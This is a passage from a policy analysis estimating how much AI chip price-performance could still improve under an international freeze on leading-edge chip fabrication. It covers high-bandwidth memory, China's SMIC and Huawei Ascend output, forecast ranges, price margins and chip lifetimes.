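A rule against logic production at 5 nm and below would still allow most of these techniques. Older fabs can make interposers and capacitor wafers, which don't need the smallest features. Memory makers use their own names for process nodes, so a limit of "5 nm" would not clearly apply to them. A ban on EUV lithography would affect memory makers more, since they use it for some layers of their newest memory.

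MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, lists HBM fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly among the steps that inspectors would monitor. Its limits on hardware research would probably also cover new generations of HBM and perhaps new packaging methods.

However, the draft measures computing capacity only in operations per second, which Scher and colleagues consider more important than memory. Sixteen H200s would therefore count the same as 16 H100s and could stay unmonitored, even though the H200s generate text 28% to 45% faster. The discrepancy is small now but would grow if someone bonded much faster memory to the same processor.

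Limiting HBM could also be more precise than limiting leading-edge logic. It would mostly affect AI chips, spare phone processors, and free memory wafers for other products.

### The gain with HBM and without it

If HBM remains available, better packaging yields could provide up to 1.2× at production cost and better power delivery up to 1.4×, for a combined 1.7×. Adding the full 1.4× from faster memory would bring the total to 2.4×, but only if that memory cost no more than today's, and memory prices have risen recently. For training, a reasonable range is a one-off gain of 1× to 1.7×, with a middle value of 1.3×, which is less than 3% a year when spread over ten years. Text generation might gain between 1.2× and 2×, but the upper end depends on bonded memory, which Ma and Patterson still treat as a research problem.

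Without HBM, new chips would start with much less memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson list a module of LPDDR5, the low-power memory used in phones, at 51 GB per second. Sixteen of them would give a chip with the H100's processor about a quarter of the H100's bandwidth, and it would generate text at about a quarter of the speed. Training would slow less. If an H100 spends a fifth of a training run on work limited by memory bandwidth, that part would take four times as long, and the whole run would proceed at 1 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 4) = 63% of its former speed.

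Removing HBM from a B200 would also save more than half its production cost, although the replacement memory would offset some of that saving. A state that pays production cost might therefore lose little training per dollar on the chip itself, but it would need more chips, servers and network links for the same run. A buyer paying market prices would probably lose closer to the full 37%.

Graphcore claimed that its processors, which use neither HBM nor a node below 7 nm, gave better performance per dollar than Nvidia's A100 and H100 on most AI work. Its slides also list only 6,000 of them in data centres worldwide, which suggests that few customers were convinced.

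Stacked flash memory could replace some HBM for text generation. Ma and Patterson expect a stack to hold 512 GB and match the read speed of an HBM4 stack. But flash wears out with repeated writes, and training rewrites every weight at each step. A ban on HBM would therefore be harder to evade for training than for running finished models, if it also covered HBM from Chinese manufacturers.

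## What Chinese fabs could supply outside a freeze

If China stayed outside a fabrication freeze, its fabs would be the largest remaining source of new AI chips. They are also the best evidence of what an industry can do without EUV machines, because China's chipmakers have tried to advance while export controls kept those machines out of the country.

An agreement like the one MIRI proposes would make China a founding member, and inspectors would monitor Chinese fabs as they would TSMC's. Forecasts of Chinese output therefore matter only if China refuses to join a freeze, or joins and later leaves. China's experience making chips without EUV matters in every case, because fabs in member countries could copy its methods if leading-edge fabs were shut down.

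### Printing fine features with DUV machines

The closest spacing of lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

smallest spacing = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens can use. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the best DUV machines hold a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the aperture to about 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nm with 193 nm light. A standard EUV machine, with an aperture of 0.33, can in theory reach about 20 nm.

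SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes chips with metal wires only 32.5 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor and worked out how SMIC makes features this fine. For the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, SMIC starts by printing lines 128 nm apart. It coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then etches away the line, leaving two thin walls in its place and reducing the spacing to 64 nm. Repeating the process on those walls reduces the spacing to 32 nm. Further exposures then cut the lines into separate pieces.

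Each additional exposure takes machine time and has to line up with everything already on the wafer. Chris Mack, a lithography expert interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, says three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper when it replaces four. Designers can leave more room for misalignment, but that makes the chip bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

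Alignment is a particular problem for Chinese fabs because export rules bar the most precise DUV machines. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts the limit on exports at an accuracy of 1.5 nm, while the best machines achieve less than 1 nm. According to Tom's Hardware, yield can collapse abruptly once alignment errors exceed what the wiring layers can tolerate.

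### SMIC's nodes, yields and capacity

SMIC's second 7 nm-class process, N+2, reached Huawei's phones in 2023, and its third, N+3, followed in late 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis puts N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of N6, TSMC's improved 7 nm node. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology that comes closer to a true 5 nm equivalent.

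Chinese fabs have increased chip density steadily but slowly. Ahmad and Wagner find that N+3 reduced the height of a standard circuit cell and the spacing of its transistor gates by 9.5% each. Together, these changes fit 22% more circuitry into the same area, a gain of about 9% a year. Epoch AI expects the next step, N+4, to add another 20% by 2028, or about 6% a year. It expects TSMC's best node to remain about twice as dense throughout.

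Mack says that node names "have almost no meaning", which is a problem for anyone drafting a freeze. A ban on "5 nm and below" might not cover N+4, even though N+4 would be much denser than N6. Limiting a single dimension would not work much better, because N+3's wires are closer together than the wires in Intel's far more advanced 18A process, which are 36 nm apart. A ban on EUV machines would be clearer, but it would leave SMIC's whole method legal.

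Estimates of SMIC's yield differ widely. A press report reposted on a forum as SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* gives about 30% for a 5 nm process and a price about 50% above TSMC's. Wccftech discusses a rumour of up to 70% and advises readers to distrust it. Neither figure means much without the size of the chip. If defects fall at random, yield depends on area:

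yield = 0.70 ^ (area / 137 mm²)

Epoch assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. At the same defect rate, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, and only 12% of 800 mm² dies. The same factory could therefore have a yield of 70% for phone chips and about 30% for AI chips.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that low yields make N+3 unsuitable for large AI chips. Huawei seems to have partly avoided this problem by using smaller dies. Epoch reports that Huawei's latest AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses N+3 and has two dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with two of about 665 mm² in its predecessor, the 910C.

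The yield formula also gives a rough cost. Suppose an N+3 wafer costs $24,000, which is 50% more than SemiAnalysis's figure for an H100 wafer. About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on the wafer and about 50 work, so each working die costs $480 and a pair costs nearly $1,000. The two dies in Nvidia's B200 together cost about $900 and do 4.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as that pair. On these assumptions, processor silicon for a given amount of computing costs about five times as much in China. The wafer price is the weakest assumption because it is based on the forum post.

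Capacity is uncertain by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that all of China produced fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, in early 2026. The first figure is capacity and the second is output, but idle machines are unlikely to explain such a large gap when demand is so strong. Nikkei's sources said that China aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. SMIC's rival Hua Hong has reportedly also started making small numbers of 7 nm chips.

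Either estimate would cover Huawei's current needs. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 50 good dies per wafer, those chips would need about 43,000 wafers. That is three weeks of SMIC's capacity by the higher estimate, or a little over two months of China's output by the lower one.

### Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

Huawei updated its plans in September 2026. The Ascend figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second.

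| Chip | Available | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | None | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
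| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

Huawei's newest chip has half the 8-bit speed of one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, performs 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second in training, more than Huawei's Ascend 980 would in 2029.

The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 gives 3.4 times the 950DT's 4-bit speed per dollar, 2.25 times its 8-bit speed, and the same memory bandwidth. Huawei's chips therefore come closest to competing at generating text, which depends mostly on bandwidth.

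Peak figures probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips in practice because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers rated the Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100's performance, while Epoch's estimates imply that its peak 16-bit speed is about 79% of the H100's. Huawei says that tests of the 950DT have gone well and that it expects many Chinese developers to begin training on it in 2027.

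Nvidia's 7 nm A100, which uses about 1.3 joules per trillion 16-bit operations, is a reasonable stand-in for estimating power use. If the Ascend 950 is equally efficient and runs 16-bit operations at half its 8-bit speed, it draws about 650 watts. Four years of electricity for one chip, including cooling, would cost about $1,300 at the lowest Chinese price of $0.04 per kWh, or 6% of the chip's assumed price. Ascend 950s with the combined capacity of 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s. The extra power would add little to the cost of a secret project but would make it easier to find.

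### Linking many weaker chips

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and a project using weaker chips needs a larger number of chips. Each of the 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack can send 900 GB per second to any other chip in the rack, but only about 100 GB per second to chips outside it.

Huawei extends its fast network across many racks. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips in 16 racks at about 400 GB per second per chip. Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed to hold 64 chips in a rack, with 16 racks forming a group of 1,024 chips and eight groups forming the full system of 8,192. The full system would have the peak 8-bit speed of about 4,100 H100s, or 25 Nvidia racks filled with B300s.

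Each chip can send 1 TB per second into the larger network, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. Programmers therefore have to arrange the work so that the heaviest traffic stays between neighbouring chips. The only physical SuperPoD Huawei had shown publicly by July 2026 contained 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum.

A system spread over many racks needs optical links, which use a lot of power. Huawei plans a 4,096-chip system for 2027 in which 5,500 new optical modules replace tens of thousands of conventional ones. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960*, Huawei claims this saves more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per chip. The conventional links must therefore use at least 134 watts per chip, about a fifth of the power of a whole H100, which has the same 8-bit speed as the Ascend 960. At $0.04 per kWh, supplying 134 watts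 for four years costs less than $200.

### Memory, stockpiles and imported machines

Most analysts consider HBM, rather than processor dies, the main limit on Chinese AI chip production. Chinese firms had acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks by 2025, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, with a little more from XMC, a smaller firm.

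Epoch cites SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT gets about a third as many bits from a wafer of ordinary memory as Western firms do, and attributes only about a third of that shortfall to its older process. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one HBM generation behind, while Epoch puts it two behind.

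Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch now estimates 1.5 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship a similar number. About half of the chips in Epoch's estimate are 950PRs, which probably use memory similar to the cheaper kind found in phones. Leftover and smuggled HBM explains most of the remaining gap between the prediction and Epoch's estimate.

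Huawei's 950PR is evidence that a shortage of HBM would limit training less than the forecasts imply. Huawei sells the chip for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. At 8 bits, it can do about 625 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 590 for the H100, which has trained many large models. It also has more memory capacity than the H100. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading models because reinforcement learning involves generating so much text. They have a point about the 950PR's speed, but the H100's bandwidth is about as low relative to its arithmetic. Inspectors who identified AI chips by their HBM would also miss the 950PR.

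Chinese fabs still rely on foreign machines, and export controls have been far from a complete embargo. Patel and colleagues report that ASML can still sell China a DUV model capable of 7 nm production, and that Japanese toolmakers often have months to fill Chinese orders before matching American rules. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in between. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of the controls.

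SMIC's record therefore overstates what a country could achieve if it were cut off completely. A coalition that learned from the gaps could enforce its rules on the day it announced them. Even a perfect embargo would leave Chinese fabs with the machines they have already bought, and controls encourage local firms to make replacements. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese buyers switching to domestic chips partly to protect themselves against new controls.

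Lithography is the hardest part for China to replace with domestic equipment. Heise online describes Chinese machines as suitable for nodes down to 28 nm. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, July 2026) covers a report of new Chinese-made DUV machines, and Kwang and Lee write that China is said to have begun mass-producing immersion models. If these machines are precise enough for multiple patterning, an embargo on DUV equipment would no longer stop China from building more 7 nm fabs. No published yield figures yet show that they are this precise.

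### The Chinese EUV programme

In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in China had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, partly from components of older ASML systems (summarised in TrendForce, 2025). According to the report, the machine generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but the report's sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

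Later news adds little about the date. In October 2026, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but did not say when it would be ready, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In November, a company called EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million to develop a light source. Another Russian report, *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), says the company has built a prototype and intends to turn droplets of tin into light-emitting plasma with solid-state lasers, instead of the carbon dioxide lasers that the rest of the industry uses. EUVIC's chief executive says the prototype is already good enough to find defects in chips and test light-sensitive coatings. A production machine also needs extremely accurate mirrors and has to run reliably for months.

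Epoch doubts that Chinese EUV machines will matter before 2030. That seems right, since a first working chip in 2030 would probably still be years from volume production. But if a freeze lasts ten years or more and China stays outside it, the Chinese EUV programme is a serious gap in the freeze. Moving from N+4 to a node like TSMC's current 3 nm process would fit about 60% more transistors into the same area.

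### Forecasts of output to 2030

Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. At 8-bit speeds, that many H100s equal about 390,000 B300s. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by the Hudson Institute, gives a lower figure of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 2% of American output. Number format may explain part of the difference, because a B300 is as fast as 4.5 of Huawei's Ascend 950s at 8 bits but almost seven at 4 bits.

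Most of the more optimistic forecasts are for the share of China's own market that Chinese firms supply. Morgan Stanley expects this share to rise from 42% in 2025 to 70% in 2030, and CSIS cites a TrendForce projection of 50% for 2026.

| Year | Sceptical forecasts | Optimistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2% of American output (Institute for Progress); under 4% of Nvidia's (Epoch AI) | Half of China's AI chip market (TrendForce) |
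| 2028 | About 1 million H100-equivalents from domestic HBM, 1% of Nvidia's output (Epoch AI) | Independence in memory by 2027–2028 (Futurum) |
| 2030 | No Chinese EUV production until later (Epoch AI) | 70% of China's AI chip market (Morgan Stanley); 12–18 million H100-equivalents if memory expands very quickly (Epoch AI's high scenario) |

The two columns are consistent. Export controls keep China's AI chip market small, so Chinese firms can supply most of it while making a tiny share of the world's AI chips.

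For a halt, Huawei's absolute output matters more than how it compares with Nvidia's. Barnett puts a frontier training run at 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. Huawei's estimated 2026 output would be enough for nearly nine sites at the top of that range, and a leading-edge shutdown would stop Nvidia's production but not Huawei's. Epoch's forecast of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 could also be too low for training, because it leaves out chips without HBM. If SMIC devoted 60,000 wafers a month to Ascend 950 dies, at 50 good dies per wafer, it could make 18 million chips a year, equivalent to about 9 million H100s. That is an upper limit, because SMIC has other customers and the chips would also need enough memory and packaging.

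### How fast Chinese compute per dollar could improve

Huawei's plans imply that 8-bit speed per chip will rise 3.6-fold between the 950DT in late 2026 and the 970 in late 2028, or 90% a year. Most of that would come from putting more silicon in each package. Epoch expects the move to N+4 to contribute only 1.2×, which leaves a factor of three for larger dies, additional dies and better design. A rough production cost shows how much of the gain would reach a buyer:

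| | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 970 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, relative to the 950DT | 1 | 3.6 |
| Processor silicon | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Memory at $15 per GB | $2,200 | $4,300 |
| Total for these parts | $3,200 | $7,300 |

The calculation assumes three times the silicon at an unchanged price and yield. Speed rises 3.6-fold and cost 2.3-fold, so compute per dollar improves about 1.6-fold in two years, or 25% a year. But the 970's memory also has to be much faster. If that memory cost $30 per GB instead of $15, the improvement would disappear.

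The last generation improved by less than 25%. Epoch's figures imply that the 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 1,330 mm² of silicon, and that the 950, about a year later, performs about 500 trillion on 800 mm². That is 7% more per square millimetre, and it may overstate the improvement because the 950 appears to have moved some of its input and output circuits to separate dies. The 950 also added 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, a one-off gain that Nvidia's chips already have.

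Huawei's main plan for improving chips further without EUV is to stack layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that LogicFolding raised a phone chip's transistor density by 53.5%. That figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. The fab still has to process both layers, so the cost per transistor may not fall. Stacking does shorten connections, which helps performance, and Huawei claims a 13% higher peak clock speed. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Large dies will be harder to stack. If Huawei bonded untested 400 mm² dies with a 35% yield, both dies would work in only 12% of pairs.

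A reasonable range for growth in Chinese compute per dollar is therefore 0% to 25% a year until 2030, with 10% as a middle value. Chinese chips would take more than eight years to match the 8-bit speed per dollar of today's B300 at 10% growth, and less than four at 25%. Under a node freeze, they would do little to improve the world's best price-performance for several years.

Subsidies make all these prices less reliable. A state investment fund has put $2 billion into CXMT, and Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030 assumes heavy government support. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion. SMIC is profitable as a company, but it could still be selling 7 nm wafers for less than they cost to make. If the state paid a third of the cost of an Ascend chip that sells for $20,000, the full cost would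 be $30,000, and the B300's advantage in 8-bit speed per dollar would grow from 2.25 to 3.4 times. A government that wanted the chips badly enough could pay the difference, and the supply of wafers, memory and working machines would then limit how many it could get.

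## Combining the routes into a residual improvement rate

Multiplying the gains from design, packaging and better use of existing nodes would overstate how much progress is still possible under a freeze, because some of those gains come only once and some are the same gain counted twice. The cost of computing can also double or halve while the technology stays the same, which further complicates the estimate.

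### Gains that come once and gains that recur

Four-bit training, better packaging yields and steadier power delivery each bring a one-off gain, which adds less to the average yearly rate of improvement the longer a freeze lasts. A 1.5× gain averages 50% a year over one year, 4% a year over ten years and 1.4% a year over thirty.

Gradual refinement of chip designs compounds at perhaps 5% a year, but probably not forever. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020), a survey, shares Fuchs and Wentzlaff's view that these returns diminish but doesn't estimate where they end.

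Under a node freeze, AI chips could also move to the best existing node. Suppose a newer node let Nvidia put 1.6 times as many transistors in a B200, with the same memory and packaging. If each transistor cost the same as before, the chip would cost about 10% more to make and offer 1.45 times as much peak speed per dollar. If each transistor cost twice as much, as Bajarin expects by TSMC's A16 node, the chip would offer only about 1.15 times as much. AI chips would gain nothing from this route if they already used the best node when the freeze began.

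### Where the gains overlap

Suppose a chip spends 60% of a training run on arithmetic and 40% waiting for data. Memory that is twice as fast would halve the wait and make the run 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25 times as fast. Software that hides three-quarters of the wait would make it 1 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 1.43 times as fast. Both changes together would leave an eighth of the wait and make the run 1 / (0.6 + 0.05) = 1.54 times as fast. Multiplying the two separate gains would overstate this as 1.79×, which is more than the 1 / 0.6 = 1.67× gained by removing the wait entirely.

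Improvements to different parts of the job can have the opposite effect. Doubling the speed of arithmetic alone would make this run 1.43 times as fast. Doubling the speed of memory as well would make it twice as fast, slightly more than the product of the two separate speedups.

Published comparisons often mix hardware and software gains. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation did a year ago. The B300's 4-bit speed is less than seven times the H100's 8-bit speed, so a factor of more than four must come from software, memory and faster links. Multiplying the 30× by a separate estimate of software progress would therefore count some of the software gain twice.

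Low-precision training is the easiest gain to count twice, as both hardware and algorithmic progress, because it needs new circuits and new training methods. We count it as a hardware gain here because it reduces the chip area and energy each operation needs, not the number of operations. Any rate of algorithmic progress combined with it should therefore include only reductions in the number of operations.

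The estimate below counts only the saving from moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, because the starting point already includes the saving from 16 to 8 bits. Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 16 H100s by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. At that rate, the chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which the draft prohibits training.

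### A ceiling on the gains and the time to approach it

A simple formula describes progress that starts quickly and then slows as the remaining ideas run out:

gain(t) = G^(1 − e^(−t/τ))

G is the total gain that designers and manufacturers could ever achieve under the freeze. The time constant τ (tau) is the number of years they take to achieve about 63% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. With G = 10 and τ = 10 years, compute per dollar is multiplied by 1.25 after one year, 2.5 after five and 4.3 after ten. Steady growth of 40% a year would multiply it by 5.4 after five years and 29 after ten.

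The table gives low, central and high inputs for a node freeze that leaves design unrestricted. The inputs are based on production cost, so changes in profit margins don't affect them.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off design gains | 1.3× | 1.7× | 4× | Tests of 4-bit training, sparsity and simpler circuits |
| All later design gains | 1.1× | 2× | 4.5× | Past gains in Nvidia and Bitcoin chips |
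| Packaging and power delivery | 1× | 1.3× | 1.7× | B200 yields and Graphcore's Bow |
| Move to the best existing node | 1× | 1.2× | 1.5× | Calculation above |
| Product | 1.4× | 5.3× | 46× | |
| **Ceiling G, after overlap** | **1.4×** | **4×** | **20×** | Judgement |
| **Time constant τ** | **5 years** | **8 years** | **10 years** | Judgement |

The evidence supports the ranges better than it supports the central values. The low and high figures for later design gains are two estimates of how much Nvidia's chips improved from the K20X to the H100, excluding gains from number formats and sparsity. The central value of 2× is roughly the gain Bitcoin miners achieved. At 5% a year, it would take 14 years to reach.

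The deduction for overlap is larger in the high case because that case assumes every route reaches the top of its range. Sparsity and 4-bit numbers may not work well together, for example, and much of Nvidia's past design gain came from complex instructions, which can add little more. The 20× ceiling is still twice the further efficiency gain that Dally expects.

There is less evidence for τ. Known one-off gains could arrive within one or two chip generations (about two to four years), while later design work would continue for more than a decade. The central value lies between these timescales. τ rises with the ceiling because a longer list of improvements should take longer to exhaust.

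| Case | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Average yearly growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.06× | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 3% |
| Central | 1.18× | 1.9× | 2.7× | 3.6× | 10% |
| High | 1.33× | 3.2× | 6.6× | 13× | 21% |

In the central case, growth averages 14% a year for the first five years, 7% for the next five and 3% in the second decade, so a single rate for a thirty-year freeze would be misleading. The first-year figures are probably too high, because a new design takes about 18 months to become a working chip and gains arrive in steps.

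The ten-year gain depends more on the ceiling than on the pace. Halving τ in the central case raises the gain from 2.7× to 3.6×, and doubling it lowers the gain to 1.9×. With τ kept at eight years, the gain is 1.3× under the low ceiling and 8.5× under the high one.

These figures assume that nobody finds a quite different way of making chips. If Barnett is right that new semiconductor processes take decades to mature, that assumption should matter little in the first ten years, but it is less safe for a longer freeze.

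### Profit margins and scarcity prices

Buyers could see much faster or slower progress than this because they pay market prices. Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates a margin of about 80% for the B200 chip alone, but notes that Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on the larger systems in which it sells most of its chips.

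Nvidia took in $115.8 billion that quarter. It spent about $29 billion on making its products and $9.2 billion on research and other operating expenses. It could have cut its prices by two-thirds, sold the same number of chips and still broken even. Compute per dollar would then have tripled, which is more than the central estimate for ten years of technical progress.

A lower margin can reflect higher costs instead of lower prices. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). If its prices stay the same, its costs will have risen by about 13%, and buyers will gain nothing. Memory may be part of the reason. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have reached $390 billion, and that multiyear memory contracts account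 for most of the latest increase.

Scarcity can also push prices up for years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. After those five months, a dollar rented 28% less computing on the same chip. Technical progress of 10% a year would take more than three years to make up the loss.

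Other measures disagree about the size of the increase but mostly show the same direction:

- Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an October 2026 analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which rents since January had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100.
- EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same chip in the same month.
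- Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the median posted price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026. For chips released from 2020 to 2023 it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

High rental prices can cancel the benefit of a new chip generation. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, about 3.5 times the H100's transaction price in October. The B200 is only 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, so renting it for 16-bit work would buy about a third less computing per dollar. The two prices come from different dates and perhaps different methods, but those differences can't easily explain so large a gap.

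Memory prices have been even harder to predict. In October 2025, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to fall the following year, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). By June 2026, it expected them to rise several-fold in 2027, as 鉅亨網's *AI記憶體超級循環來了 明年HBM合約價看漲數倍* (2026) reports in Chinese. Ordinary memory became scarce too:

| Quarter | Rise in contract price over the previous quarter | Source for TrendForce's figure |
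|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 45–50% | Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) |
| Early 2026 | 55–60% (forecast) | Evertiq |
| Spring 2026 | About 80% | IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) |
| Summer 2026 | About 40% | IT之家 |
| Late 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) |

Multiplied together, these increases come to more than sixfold, although the series mixes forecasts with later estimates. SemiAnalysis also reports that server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs rose, and that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations as a result.

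The memory market suggests that owners of older factories could charge more during a shutdown if newer factories couldn't supply enough. In the third quarter of 2026, three Taiwanese companies that make memory on mature processes increased their revenue by 49% to 74% from the previous quarter. 聯合新聞網 attributes this partly to sharply higher prices and to demand that the three largest producers no longer met. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) predicts that transistors will become much cheaper once process technology stops improving, because manufacturers will replace their equipment less often, and that may still be true in the long run.

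A halt would reduce demand for chips by banning large training runs, but SemiAnalysis attributes much of the 2026 shortage to running finished models, which MIRI's draft would still allow. A secret project might also have to pay smugglers a premium.

Price changes could reasonably do anything from halving compute per dollar, if scarcity doubles prices, to tripling it, if Nvidia's profits disappear. Spread over ten years, that would change the central technical rate of 10% a year to between 3% and 23%. A state that makes its own chips would see little of this variation because it never paid Nvidia's margin.

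### What happens to chips already in use

Total computing capacity depends on how long existing chips last as well as on new production. Companies publish accounting lives more often than failure rates, but an accounting life is an estimate of how long a chip will be worth using, and a chip can become unprofitable while it still works.

Estimates of that economic life range from two years to more than six. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the three largest cloud companies write off servers over six years, and expects five to become more typical. ARPU reports that the cloud company Scaleway assumes three years, and Hashrate Index reports that the investor Michael Burry argues for two to three. A GPU cloud executive quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* says that chips remain usable for more than six years.

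Recent prices favour the longer estimates. Andreessen Horowitz found rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips had lost value evenly over six years. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, close to their 2023 price. Nvidia's V100 is almost ten years old but can still run some medium-sized language models. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that the 32 GB version now resells at a premium of about $200.

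A freeze would probably make chips stay in use longer still. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing quickly, and a freeze would weaken that reason. Owners would gain little from replacing working chips and would tend to keep them until they broke. The physical failure rate would then determine how fast the stock shrank. If 5% of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 60% would remain after ten years. At 10% a year, 35% would remain, and at 20%, 11%.

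Total compute can therefore fall while compute per dollar rises. Suppose existing chips provide 100 units of compute and a tenth of them fail each year. After a shutdown, older fabs add 3 units in the first year, and their output grows 9% a year because each dollar buys more. Total compute falls to 74 units after five years and 67 after ten, even though a dollar spent on new chips by then buys 2.4 times as much as it did at the start. After that, the total begins to recover because new production exceeds failures.

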